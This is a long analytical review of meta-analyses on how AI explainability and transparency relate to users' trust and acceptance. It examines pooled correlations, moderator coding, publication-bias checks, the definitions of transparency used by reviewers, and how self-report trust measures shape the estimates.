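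The left-hand column also passes a stricter test. On Fisher's scale, the variance of a correlation from n people is about 1/(n − 3), so the precision of the fixed-effect average gives an estimate of the total number of participants. Its Z value of 38.842 implies about 35,500 people, or roughly 395 per study. With 90 studies of about that size and an I-squared of 78%, tau-squared should be close to 0.009, which is the published value. The numbers therefore seem to come from a real calculation on about 90 correlations, though the test can't show whether those were the right correlations to include.

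Atf and Lewis also describe the size of the correlation inconsistently. They call it "moderate" in the abstract. In the results, they define correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak and call this one weak, but later in the section they call it "moderate" again. In the conclusion they call it "low" and "modest". It is weak by their own scale, so the abstract slightly overstates it.

### What went into the average

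Atf and Lewis report that 60 of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Yet they excluded qualitative and mixed studies that did not report statistical indicators. Both statements can be true if the 30 studies turned their observations into numbers, for example by coding each interview as trusting or distrusting. But it would be surprising if a third of the sample did this, and Atf and Lewis don't explain how an interview study yielded a correlation.

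This could change the result a good deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 90 studies count equally. The published figure would then be the same whether the 30 qualitative studies averaged 0.10 and the 60 questionnaire studies about 0.24, or the qualitative studies averaged 0.30 and the questionnaire studies about 0.14.

The article also omits the procedure for converting results into correlations. Atf and Lewis list the correlation coefficient among the required indicators, so they may have kept only studies that reported one. That would have excluded many experiments, which usually report group averages. If they included experiments and converted the averages, their result depends partly on which conversion they used.

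An I-squared of 78% is a good reason to look for moderators, the features of a study that predict whether its effect is large or small. Atf and Lewis recorded each study's topic and trust measure, and counted how systems presented explanations. Interactive dashboards were used in 40 studies, written accounts in 25, charts and other visual displays in 20, and explanations at several levels of expertise in 5. They could have compared the average correlation for dashboards with the average for written accounts, but they report no such comparison.

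A systematic review from 2026, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, suggests what such a comparison might find. It covers 20 papers on explainability, with 285 participants on average. Several studies found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly in complex visual tasks where a heatmap showed which parts of an image had influenced the AI. Others found that explanations, especially several kinds at once, made the task more mentally demanding or slowed people down, and sometimes did not improve trust. If this pattern holds more widely, the task and the amount of explanation account for part of the spread between 0.01 and 0.37, which is more useful for a designer to know than the average.

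The average may also combine explanations that had different purposes. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between trust enforcement, which means getting people to trust a system by showing them selected information, and trust empowerment, which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. For example, a bank that shows customers only the favourable parts of its fraud software's record is practising enforcement. If it also published the frauds the software missed, it would be practising empowerment. Atf and Lewis write that their definition of trust covers both, but we expect the two to have different effects. Enforcement succeeds only if trust goes up, while empowerment can succeed even when trust goes down, because a user may learn that a system is bad at the job she wants it for.

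### The check for publication bias

Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias with a funnel plot. They judged it symmetrical and noted that most of the points fell inside the funnel. They do not report Egger's regression or any other statistical test for bias.

The number of points inside the funnel is weak evidence of whether studies are missing. With an I-squared of 78%, the results are spread about twice as widely as they would be from sampling error alone. If the sides of the funnel mark the usual 95% limits, about a third of the points should fall outside them whether or not any studies are missing.

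The two averages offer slightly better evidence. When small studies exaggerate an effect, the random-effects average tends to be higher than the fixed-effect average because it gives small studies more weight. Here it is a little lower, at 0.196 against 0.204, which is mildly reassuring if the studies differed much in size, but the article does not show whether they did.

Neither check would detect a bias that affects large and small studies alike, such as researchers mentioning trust in an abstract only when the result is interesting. The article also doesn't rate the quality of the individual studies, so it can't show whether the weaker ones found larger effects.

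### Is explainability a minor source of trust?

Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is neither the only factor nor the main one. Their data support the first part if "contributes" means only that the two are correlated. But they also write that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", which is a causal claim. That claim would be justified if most of the 90 studies had randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, but they do not report how many did.

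To show that explainability is not the main factor, Atf and Lewis would have to compare it with other factors, but they pooled results only for explainability. Its correlation of 0.196 with trust leaves about 96% of the variation in trust unexplained. Part of that is measurement noise, and the rest could be spread over dozens of influences, each weaker than explainability.

Atf and Lewis recommend adding ethical safeguards, user engagement and attention to the needs of each field, and they warn that too much emphasis on explainability could hide deeper sources of distrust. They may be right, but they pooled no data on any of this, so the recommendation is based on the other literature they cite.

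Rehman compares predictors, but in only one survey. Trust was more strongly associated with how accurate people thought the system was (standardized coefficient 0.49) than with how well they felt they understood it (0.39). In this model, explainability was linked to trust only through understanding, and multiplying the coefficients for the two steps (0.349 and 0.388) gives an association of about 0.14. These regression coefficients should not be compared directly with a pooled correlation of 0.196, but they suggest that perceived accuracy matters more for trust than explanation does.

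However, that result may partly reflect how trust is measured. Everett and colleagues point out that trust questionnaires often ask whether a system is reliable, which overlaps with asking whether it is accurate, so a strong association between perceived accuracy and trust is unsurprising. They also cite a 2022 paper by Nussberger and colleagues, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in artificial intelligence*, whose title suggests that explainability matters less to people than accuracy. It is therefore plausible that explainability is a secondary influence, but the evidence comes mostly from outside the meta-analysis.

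### Trustworthiness as the target

The other main conclusion is that designers should aim to make systems trustworthy instead of trying to raise trust. The reasoning is that designers can work directly on trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, while trust is the user's choice. If designers neglect trustworthiness, users will either lose trust in an undependable system or trust it by mistake and possibly come to harm. It is therefore better to build a trustworthy system even if users do not trust it at first.

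This argument is sensible, but it would be just as strong if the correlation were zero or 0.6. The article gives no figures on how reliable the systems in the 90 studies were, so it can't show whether the people who reported more trust were right to trust the systems more. The weak correlation does help the argument in one practical way, because designers who stop using explanations to win trust lose less than they might have feared.

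Atf and Lewis's reading of the result also fits poorly with a passage they quote from Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models may lead to distrust as well as trust, because such models let users tell whether to trust them. On that view, a low average correlation is not disappointing, and a high one could be a warning sign. Yet elsewhere in the article, Atf and Lewis treat increased trust as the benefit of explainability.

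People may also fail to notice that a system is trustworthy. Everett and colleagues expect that building trustworthy systems will usually increase trust, but they stress that people judge a system from limited cues and differ even in how accurate they think it is. Suppose a clinic installs a program that reads X-rays very reliably but displays only its diagnosis. Doctors who cannot tell that it is reliable may ignore it, and a short explanation or a record of its past results could persuade them to use it. Reliability should still come first, because persuading doctors to use a bad program would do harm.

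## Li, Lai and Wang on transparency and acceptance of AI

Atf and Lewis's average concerns trust, but a company considering adding explanations may care more about whether people will use its system. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Marketing*, pooled studies of acceptance, which covers both a good opinion of a system and a decision to use it. It includes 287 effect sizes from 136 studies in 61 publications, with 119,358 participants.

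Li, Lai and Wang found that people accept an AI slightly more when they know what data it uses, though the evidence is borderline. Showing people how the AI works had no clear effect, but that result is based on only seven of the 287 effect sizes. Neither result measures what happens when a designer adds an explanation to an existing system.

### A comparison between an AI and a person

Li and colleagues included only experiments and quasi-experiments that compared people's responses to an AI with their responses to a human in the same role. The effect size is

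d = (mean for AI − mean for human) / pooled standard deviation,

so a negative value means that people preferred the human. The average was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08). If we pick at random one person who responded to an AI and one who responded to a human, the AI gets the better response about 46 times in 100.

The effect sizes varied widely, from −2.04 to 1.53, with the middle half between about −0.43 and 0.26 and an I-squared of 93%. People preferred the AI in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

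To explain this variation, Li and colleagues tested features of the AI (including its transparency), the task, the participants and the research method as moderators of the gap between AI and human. The transparency coefficient is the gap in comparisons where the AI was transparent minus the gap in those where it was not.

That can differ a lot from the effect of an explanation. Suppose patients rate how willing they are to follow a diagnosis, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. They give a doctor 5.0 and an AI 4.4, so d is −0.5. In a second experiment, both the doctor and the AI explain the diagnosis, and both ratings rise by 0.4. The explanation raises acceptance of the AI by a third of a standard deviation, but d is still −0.5 and the coefficient for transparency would be zero. If only the AI had explained the diagnosis, d would have been −0.17 and the coefficient 0.33.

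The coefficient can also be positive when explanations have no effect. This would happen if researchers who described their AI in detail also tended to compare it with less qualified people, such as students instead of doctors.

### Input transparency and process transparency

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Input transparency is how well users understand what data the AI processes, and process transparency is how clearly they understand how it works and produces its outputs. A job applicant has input transparency if she learns that a hiring program reads her CV and test scores but not her photograph. If she also learns how the program weighs the scores against the CV, she has process transparency, which is closer to what Atf and Lewis mean by explainability.

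Li, Lai and Wang hypothesized that people would be more accepting of an AI if they knew its inputs, and also if they knew its process. They drew on theories that people adopt new technology when they find it useful, easy to use and suited to their needs. Knowing the inputs should show people what advantage the AI has over a human, let them check that it considers what they care about, and ease their worries about privacy. Knowing the process should make the AI seem less complex and uncertain, and so easier to use and trust.

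Each effect size was coded yes or no for each kind of transparency. Two coders independently classified 54 effect sizes and settled their disagreements by discussion. One of them then coded the other 233 alone. They marked 76 effect sizes as having input transparency and only seven as having process transparency.

The search and the eligibility rules help explain why there were so few. The database search combined terms for AI with words such as "acceptance", "aversion" and "usage", but had no term for transparency, explanation or trust. The requirement that studies compare AI with a human probably mattered more, because it excludes experiments that only compare an AI with explanations to the same AI without them.

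### The coefficients

Li and colleagues estimated each coefficient in three models: one with that feature alone, one with all nine AI features, and one that also included the task, the participants and the research method. They treat the third as their main result. The table gives the coefficients for both kinds of transparency, with reliability and capability for comparison. Each 95% interval is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 times its published standard error.

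| Feature of the AI | Effect sizes with it | Alone | With all AI features | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transparency | 76 | 0.15 (0.00 to 0.31) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.38) | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.29) |
| Process transparency | 7 | −0.20 (−0.59 to 0.19) | −0.36 (−0.74 to 0.02) | −0.26 (−0.62 to 0.11) |
| Reliability | 78 | 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.20) | −0.04 (−0.19 to 0.11) | −0.08 (−0.22 to 0.07) |
| Capability | 21 | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.50) | 0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.72) |

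The abstract lists four features that significantly influence acceptance, and transparency is not one of them. In the full model, people accepted an AI more if it seemed more capable than humans (0.48) or had general rather than specialist expertise (0.28). They accepted it less if it acted on its own instead of advising (−0.34) or imitated human looks or speech (−0.38).

Input transparency narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062), though Li and colleagues write that it "increases acceptance". They also express the coefficient as a 4.03% gain. This means that a random person from the group with the higher average would score above a random person from the other group about 54 times in 100 instead of 50. It does not mean that 4% more people accept the AI.

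Li, Lai and Wang report no discernible effect of process transparency on acceptance, which is fair given the coefficient's p-value of 0.165. But the confidence interval runs from a large reduction in acceptance to a small increase, so we can't conclude from the data that the effect is near zero. The estimates for the two kinds of transparency differ by 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.20 if we treat them as independent, which is weak evidence that the two kinds work differently.

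Li and colleagues tried other specifications and a different effect-size measure, dropped the features with little variation, and removed effect sizes one at a time. They report that the moderators' effects had similar directions in every alternative model, except for the cost of using the AI. Keeping the same sign through these checks doesn't make an estimate precise, and the one for process transparency is very imprecise.

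Li, Lai and Wang's advice to policymakers goes further than their data support. They recommend rules that make developers disclose the sources and types of data their systems use, and warn that strict rules on explaining algorithms could hold back capable systems. That warning may be right, but seven effect sizes can't support it. The disclosure recommendation is also broader than what the coders recorded, which was whether users could see the AI's input variables.

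Input transparency seems to help mainly in consumer uses. When Li and colleagues split the data, it was among the features that mattered more for consumers than for professionals. They had expected professionals to need clear justifications, because professionals answer to others for their decisions. They tentatively suggest that the difference arises because consumers hand over more sensitive personal data. If so, disclosing the inputs may work more by reassuring people about privacy than by helping them judge the AI.

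### Attitudes and behaviour

People preferred humans by a similar margin on attitudinal and behavioural outcomes. The average was −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.03) for the 127 attitudinal effect sizes and −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.07) for the 160 behavioural ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.738), and Li and colleagues therefore combined the two types.

However, in the full model, which adjusts for the other variables, acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour (interval −0.41 to −0.13). Other differences between the studies could hide this in the simple averages. For example, acceptance was 0.36 higher among participants who received a bonus for accuracy, so if behavioural experiments paid bonuses more often, that would raise their average.

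Each transparency coefficient combines effects on people's opinions of AI and on their choices. If an explanation improved people's opinion of an AI without changing their choices, the coefficient would fall somewhere between the two effects. Detecting such a difference would require a separate transparency coefficient for each outcome, and the seven effect sizes for process transparency are too few for that.

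The behavioural outcomes include the intention to use an AI, and only seven of the 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings. The attitudinal outcomes include beliefs about how capable or reliable the AI is and how comfortable people feel relying on it, which are close to what trust questionnaires measure. So the literatures on trust and acceptance cannot be cleanly separated.

### Other pooled estimates of acceptance and use

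Other recent meta-analyses have asked similar questions, but they offer no usable figure for transparency.

*Interaction Context is Key*, a conference paper by Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), is the closest in design. It pooled experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm does better. Across 32 studies and 89 effect sizes, the average benefit was 0.23. Changing the setting of the interaction worked best (0.55), for instance by telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful. These are effects of interventions, so they are more relevant to a designer than a difference between AI and human. But the abstract gives no separate result for explanations, and the overall 0.23 should not be used as one.

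Two other meta-analyses also compare AI with humans, as Li and colleagues do. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average effect of −0.21 across 440 effect sizes, and reactions depended on the domain and on how the researchers labeled the AI. *A Meta-Analysis of Customer Reactions to AI Agent Implementation* also found a negative average reaction, across 266 effect sizes from 50,976 participants. It includes one form of transparency, disclosure of how well the AI performs, which moderated customers' reactions. The abstract gives neither the size nor the direction of that effect.

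*Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* covers doctors and nurses. Trust had the strongest correlation with their stated intention to use such systems, at 0.73 after correction for measurement error, ahead of expected usefulness at 0.66. Transparency was not among the predictors.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments on AI advice with and without explanations and found a small extra gain from the explanations. But he measured task performance, which can improve when people reject bad advice as well as when they accept good advice.

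### If transparency predicts trust but not acceptance

Atf and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, while in Li and colleagues' data process transparency has no clear effect on acceptance. If both results are right, explanations change what people say about a system more than what they do with it. Adding explanations would then do little to win users, and higher scores on a trust questionnaire would be poor evidence that people's decisions had changed.

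*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an experiment on software that helps schedule nurses' shifts, partly fits this reading. Participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, and four said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice or more trusting of it. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were in their decisions, nor did they significantly raise scores on the trust questionnaire. The gap here is therefore between what participants said in their own words and everything else the researchers measured. The paper interprets this to mean that participants used the explanation as reassurance and did not weigh its content.

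We should also expect explanations to have a smaller effect on use than on trust. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people's trust in the AI correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations. If explanations affect use only by raising trust, and their correlation with trust is Atf and Lewis's 0.196, their correlation with use would be 0.196 × 0.425 = 0.083, or a standardized difference of about 0.17.

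With so few transparent systems in the sample, Li and colleagues would probably have missed an effect of that size. Given the standard error for process transparency, a true coefficient of 0.17 would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time. For input transparency the chance would be about 58%, and the estimate of 0.14 is close to the expected value. The null result for process transparency is therefore weak evidence that explanations fail to increase use, though the negative estimate gives no reason to think they do increase it.

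The different comparison could also account for much of the discrepancy. Earlier syntheses of trust in robots and AI found that performance or reliability matters, but in Li and colleagues' data, reliability has no detectable effect on the gap between AI and humans, even with 78 effect sizes. This is probably because the effects of reliability are harder to detect when researchers compare an AI with a human than when they compare two versions of the same machine, and the same would be true of transparency.

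Confounding is harder to assess. The coefficient for process transparency changes from −0.20 to −0.36 and then to −0.26 as Li and colleagues add other variables, so it depends partly on what else is in the model. They checked that their variables did not overlap too much, but that check can't cover features they didn't code, such as how far the AI tailors its output to the user.

The complexity of the algorithm may be one of those features. In *How Algorithm Complexity Drives the Effects on Use of Advice*, Haubitz et al. gave two groups the same advice from a fairly simple algorithm in a task about spare parts, and explained to one group how the algorithm worked. Participants said they would appreciate transparency, but the group that got the explanation followed the advice less often. A simple method is easier to explain than a complex one, and it may look less impressive afterwards. If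 several of the seven transparent systems were simple, their negative coefficient could reflect what people thought of the method once they understood it.

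## What the studies counted as transparency

Li and colleagues at least coded two kinds of transparency separately. The syntheses of trust average studies that gave their participants quite different things.

### Five treatments under one name

Suppose a walker photographs a mushroom and an app tells her it is edible. The app could explain this answer by pointing to the gills and the colour of the stem. It could describe how it works in general, by saying that it compares every photo with 50,000 labelled pictures. It could also display its confidence in the answer, say 62%. Without changing the app, a researcher could ask the walker how well she understands it. If she had sent the photo to a human guide, he could disclose that he used AI to identify the mushroom.

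There is little reason to expect all five to have the same effect on trust. She can check the reasons against the mushroom in her hand, whereas the figure of 50,000 pictures may only impress her. Displaying confidence could raise or lower her trust, since 99% would reassure her and 62% ought to make her put the mushroom down. Her rating of her own understanding is an opinion, which may be higher because she already likes the app. The guide's disclosure mainly affects what she thinks of the guide.

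Researchers use most of these methods to try to bring about appropriate trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) lists confidence scores, explanations and the communication of uncertainty among the methods used for this purpose.

Even within robotics, definitions of transparency differ. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) quotes one paper that calls transparency essentially the opposite of unpredictability, another that defines it as how well users understand a robot's abilities, intentions and constraints, and a third that equates it with the robot explaining its actions. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows the same route every day is transparent by the first definition, even if its owner doesn't know why it takes that route.

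### Where reviewers file them

The first essay in Yu's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (2025), is a meta-analysis of 104 articles on trust in AI. It found a corrected correlation of 0.26 between transparency and trust. Yu defines transparency as how apparent the AI's operating rules and inner logic are. Three other factors in the meta-analysis are closely related to transparency, so the result depends heavily on how the studies were sorted among the four.

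| What the studies varied or measured | Yu's factor | Studies | Corrected correlation with trust (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, explanations and their type, decision heuristics, interpretability | Transparency (AI-related) | 66 | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) |
| Explainability, understanding | Ability to understand (human-related) | 3 | 0.51 (−0.14 to 1.16) |
| Information richness, preciseness, personalization | Information quality (AI-related) | 23 | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) |
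| Whether an AI or a human did the task | Task performer (task-related) | 31 | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.39) |

Yu's examples list "interpretability" under the machine's characteristics and "explainability" under the user's. This is defensible because the same explanation can be clear to an engineer and useless to someone without technical training, so a rating of how understandable a system is describes the person as well as the system. But "explainability" then means different things in Yu and in Atf and Lewis. In Rehman's survey of South Korean users, explainability and understanding were separate steps on the way to trust, whereas Yu's scheme would put both in the same factor.

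The correlation of 0.51 is about twice the 0.26 for transparency, but it comes from three studies with 410 people in total, and its interval extends above 1, the maximum for a correlation. Moving those three studies into the transparency group would raise that group's average, weighted by sample size, from 0.26 to about 0.27.

Counting information quality as transparency makes a bigger difference. Yu's first essay keeps personalization and preciseness separate from transparency. The second and third redefine transparency as the perceived quality of the information an AI provides, with accuracy and personalization as two of its four facets. Under that definition, most of the 23 studies of information quality would presumably count as studies of transparency. Adding them and the three studies on understanding gives an average of about 0.29, though this is a rough figure because some of the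 studies may share participants. The average changes by only 0.03, but it would mean something quite different, because it would include the effect of receiving precise or well-tailored answers from a system that explains nothing.

Other reviewers treat transparency and explainability as separate factors but define them almost identically. One 2025 tally of factors in research on trust in AI has 41 entries for explainability, defined as how far users can understand the system's processes and decisions, and 32 for transparency, defined as how open and understandable people perceive its functions and decisions to be. These numbers count how often each factor came up, so the larger one does not mean that explainability matters more. They also don't show how many studies belong in each category, since a study's place in the tally probably depends on which word it uses.

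### What mixing does to an average

Yu explored whether the correlations depended on how studies measured trust, the form the AI took, the study design and whether the study ran online, but did not compare types of transparency. The true effects had a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives an 80% credibility interval from 0.01 to 0.51. If the true effects are roughly normally distributed, about a tenth of them fall below 0.01.

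It would be hasty to conclude from this that transparency hardly ever lowers trust, as an invented collection of studies shows. Suppose 80% of studies use a treatment that raises trust, with an average correlation of 0.35, and 20% use a treatment that lowers it, with an average of −0.10. Within each group, the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.09. The overall average is then

0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × (−0.10) = 0.26,

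and the overall standard deviation is

√(0.09² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.45²) = 0.20,

where 0.45 is the distance between the two group averages. These are Yu's figures, and the usual formula would give the same credibility interval, which just excludes zero. Yet a fifth of the studies used something that reliably damages trust. About 17% of the true effects would be negative, compared with 10% if all 66 came from a single bell curve. Neither a reported average nor a reported spread can reveal which of these situations we are in.

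Mixing the groups in this example also raises the spread from 0.09 within each group to 0.20 overall. Some of the heterogeneity in these syntheses may therefore come from the coding, and the rest from differences between users, tasks and systems. Yu's data give slight support for this. The correlation between transparency and trust varied with year of publication (p = 0.013), while the correlations for most other factors did not. Researchers may have changed what they meant by "transparency", but systems and participants also changed over those years.

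Even the studies Yu pooled that used explanations varied in what they compared. According to Yu, researchers compared explanations of different lengths, including placebo explanations, which carry no real information. They also compared past examples with rules, and pictures with text. Alam and Mueller found that explanations of particular cases went with more trust than explanations of the general case. Because both groups in such a study get an explanation, the result shows which kind people prefer, but not whether an explanation is better than none. The reviewer also has to decide which version is more transparent, and that choice determines the sign of the effect.

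The studies Yu summarizes had mixed results. In a study by Elofson, people trusted software agents more when the agents gave the rules of thumb behind their decisions. In one by Nakashima and colleagues, trust was high whether or not there were explanations. Leichtmann and colleagues found that explaining the AI's decisions raised trust, but teaching people how machine learning works did not significantly change it.

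### How much information, and for whom

Even a single type of explanation can have opposite effects on different people. The best-known example is Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), a field experiment in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless marking. The idea came from a university class in which teaching assistants had graded unevenly. The students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment, but they were upset again when he published the original and adjusted grades.

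Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to three levels of transparency. At the low level, they saw only their final grade. At the medium level, they also read a short paragraph saying that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy. At the high level, they read the paragraph and saw each raw grade and how the adjustment had changed it. Everyone had also graded their own essay, and Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if they had given themselves a grade more than two points above the one they received. Trust was the average of four ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

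| Information shown | Average trust, disappointed learners | Average trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Low: the grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium: how the system computed it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High: also the raw grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The gap between disappointed learners and the rest was about one standard deviation at the low and high levels and disappeared at the medium level. Kizilcec's explanation is that people examine a system closely only when it surprises them, and will then accept a bad result if the procedure seems fair. The raw grades may have confused them or drawn their attention back to the bad result. Learners at the medium level rated their understanding higher than those at the high level, which fits the idea that the grades were confusing.

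Transparency had no significant main effect (p = 0.42). If about half of the learners in each condition were disappointed, average trust was 3.60 at the low level of transparency, 3.71 at the medium level and 3.33 at the high level. A meta-analyst who compared the medium level with the low one would record a gain of only 0.1 points, although trust was 0.7 points higher among disappointed learners and 0.5 points lower among the rest. Comparing the high level with the low one would give a negative effect.

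The experiment had about 17 people in each cell of the table, which is few for such a detailed pattern. The interaction between disappointment and transparency is significant (p = 0.035), but the rise of 0.7 and the fall of 0.5 are each a little under two standard errors from zero. Kizilcec overstates the results in writing that they "provide strong evidence" for the hypotheses. The study suggests that the amount of information and the user's expectations can matter, but it doesn't show that a medium amount is best in general.

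One of the four trust ratings asked learners how well they understood how the system computed their grade. Understanding is therefore part of trust in this study, while Yu counts it as a human factor that predicts trust and other studies treat it as a sign of transparency. Another question asked how much learners trusted their peers to grade fairly, which concerns trust in people rather than in the algorithm.

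### Taking transparency apart

Yu attributes the inconsistent findings to researchers studying different facets of transparency, and designed two experiments to examine four of them. In both, participants took a career assessment with an AI that recommended jobs. The first experiment concerned disclosure (whether people learn how or why the AI reached its recommendation) and accuracy (whether the information it gives is correct). The second concerned clarity (whether someone with little technical knowledge can follow the information) and personalization (whether the AI tailors it to the recipient). Yu expected each facet to work through people's beliefs that the AI is able, means well and is honest.

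Yu stated two rival hypotheses about disclosure. The first was that an AI that gives its reasons may look competent and open, which should raise all three beliefs. The second was that disclosure might have no overall effect, because people who can't follow the reasons may suspect that the AI is hiding something. Kizilcec's finding that disappointed learners trusted the system least when they were shown the most information is compatible with the second hypothesis.

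Yu also expected disclosure and accuracy to interact, without predicting the direction. Suppose the AI recommends that a shy accountant become an auctioneer. If it gives no reasons, he will probably doubt it. If it explains in detail how it weighed his answers, he may decide that it knows something about him that he doesn't, and so excuse the error. Yu notes that this could lead to overtrust. If the recommendation is good, the same explanation simply confirms it. A study that used only good recommendations and one that used only bad ones could both report that disclosure raised trust, and pooling their correlations would count both results as successes.

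Including accuracy and personalization as facets of transparency mixes the quality of information with disclosure of how a system works. An AI could recommend exactly the right job to each person without disclosing anything about how it works. In Lee and See's terms, that is information about performance, not process. Yu separates accurate information from an effective AI, but the two are hard to tell apart when a system's main product is a recommendation. If reviewers adopted this typology, part of any correlation between transparency and trust would reflect only people's trust in systems that seem to be right.

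Angelopoulos and colleagues instead divided transparency into legibility (whether people can tell what a robot is doing), explainability (why it is doing it) and predictability (what it will do next). In an online experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight picture scenarios in which a robot heads for its charging station. The scenarios covered every combination of high and low levels of the three features, so about 40 people saw each one. Participants then rated the robot's transparency on 64 items, as well as their trust in robots and acceptance of them.

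This design varies each feature independently of the other two, so it can separate effects that most studies of transparency confound. But its main purpose was to build a questionnaire, and the ratings showed that people find it hard to tell the features apart. The researchers had also written items for a fourth dimension, which they call meta-understanding, the user's mental picture of how the robot works, but these items did not form a separate factor. The final scale has 26 items in three groups, for illegibility, explainability and predictability, and scores on the three were highly correlated. An early step in the analysis suggested one dominant factor. The researchers point out that people may feel they can predict something as soon as they understand it.

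If people don't separate a system's transparency from its other qualities, a survey that asks how transparent it is will mostly measure their general impression of the system, however carefully a reviewer codes the study. Only experiments that change one feature at a time could show which feature affects trust.

The three features also don't fully match the categories in earlier syntheses. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues counted predictability as part of a robot's performance, and found a correlation of 0.34 between performance and trust. The robot questionnaire counts predictability as part of transparency, so by its definition some of that correlation may be an effect of transparency.

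### Disclosing that AI was used

"Transparency" can also mean disclosing that someone used AI, and this can clearly lower trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who did not. The experiments measured trust in the user of the AI, such as a professor who had used it in grading or an investment fund, so they don't show that explanations lower trust in AI, and they don't belong in an average of trust in AI. A reviewer who searched for "transparency", "trust" and "AI" would still find the paper, and might include it if the inclusion rules didn't specify whom or what people had to trust.

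A study of trust in AI could hardly test this kind of disclosure, because people in the control group don't know that there is an AI and so can't be asked how much they trust it. The closest possible comparison is between people who believe an AI did the task and people who believe a human did it. Yu classifies such studies as "task performer", and Li and colleagues' meta-analysis consists entirely of them.

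### Which transparency the pooled figures describe

Yu's 0.26 is the easiest of the averages to interpret, since 61 of the 66 studies were experiments, and those alone average 0.25. It is roughly the effect on trust of adding an explanation or swapping one for another. It is little help in choosing which explanation to write, because it combines reasons for a single answer, descriptions of the whole system, and placebo texts. The other five studies were correlational and average 0.47, but the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.81.

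Atf and Lewis's average of 0.196 is harder to interpret because they don't say how many of their studies were experiments. Many of the studies also used dashboards, which can show reasons, confidence and past performance on one screen. The average is close to Yu's figure, but this only weakly supports either one, because the two may not measure the same thing.

The closest to a pooled estimate for knowing what data a system uses is Li and colleagues' borderline coefficient, which concerns acceptance of an AI relative to a human. Yu includes three studies of people's own sense of understanding. None of these syntheses gives a separate estimate for displays of confidence, but Yu's average may well include them. Yu cites a paper by Tuncer and Ramirez as an example of using confidence scores, and the same paper is the source of the one transparency result that Yu's checks flagged as an outlier.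 Removing that result lowers the average from 0.26 to 0.25.

The maker of the mushroom app could cite Yu's figure to support adding a line about gills and stems, though the effect may not be exactly 0.26. The figure can't be used to decide whether to display the 62%.

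## How self-report measures shape the estimate

The pooled average would depend on how researchers measured trust even if every study had tested the same explanation. Most researchers asked people to rate their trust. Ratings can rise because people trust the system more, but also because the questions overlap with what the researchers changed, or because any explanation at all makes a good impression. They can also rise without any change in how people behave.

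### How researchers measure trust

Yu sorts the measures into four types. Three are self-reports, in which researchers ask people about their beliefs ("I am confident in the system"), their general attitude ("To what extent do you trust this AI?") or their intentions, such as whether they would follow a recommendation. The fourth is behaviour, such as how often people follow the advice, how closely they monitor the system, or how much money they hand over in a game that rewards trust.

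Yu publishes a breakdown by type of trust measure for the 68 studies of AI performance, but not for the transparency studies. Of the performance studies, 42 measured trust as an attitude, 8 as an intention and 13 as behaviour. If the other 5 measured beliefs, about 80% relied on self-report.

*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), examines the content of trust questionnaires. It includes only journal articles that used questionnaires with more than one item, so its sample of 45 can't show how common questionnaires are. Thirteen of the articles gave no clear definition of trust. Another thirteen started from Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable. Only two used Lee and See's framework. The questionnaires in all but two articles covered qualities such as competence or reliability, and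 those in 24 covered qualities such as benevolence or care.

A "trust" score can be mostly a rating of competence in one study and partly a rating of kindness in another. We expect explanations to affect these ratings differently, because a list of reasons gives people evidence about an AI's competence but little about whether it means well.

The research is also loosely tied to theory. *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, 2024) summarizes a review of studies from many disciplines. Most of the articles that the reviewers read closely did not develop a model or hypothesis about trust, and many discussed trust only briefly.

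### Rating transparency and trust in one sitting

When the same people rate both transparency and trust, anything that affects both ratings creates a correlation between them. Researchers call this shared-method or common-method bias. Even a modest influence could produce a correlation of 0.20, the size of the pooled figure for explainability. If a general liking for the system accounted for a fifth of the variation in each rating, the two would correlate at that level with no other link between them.

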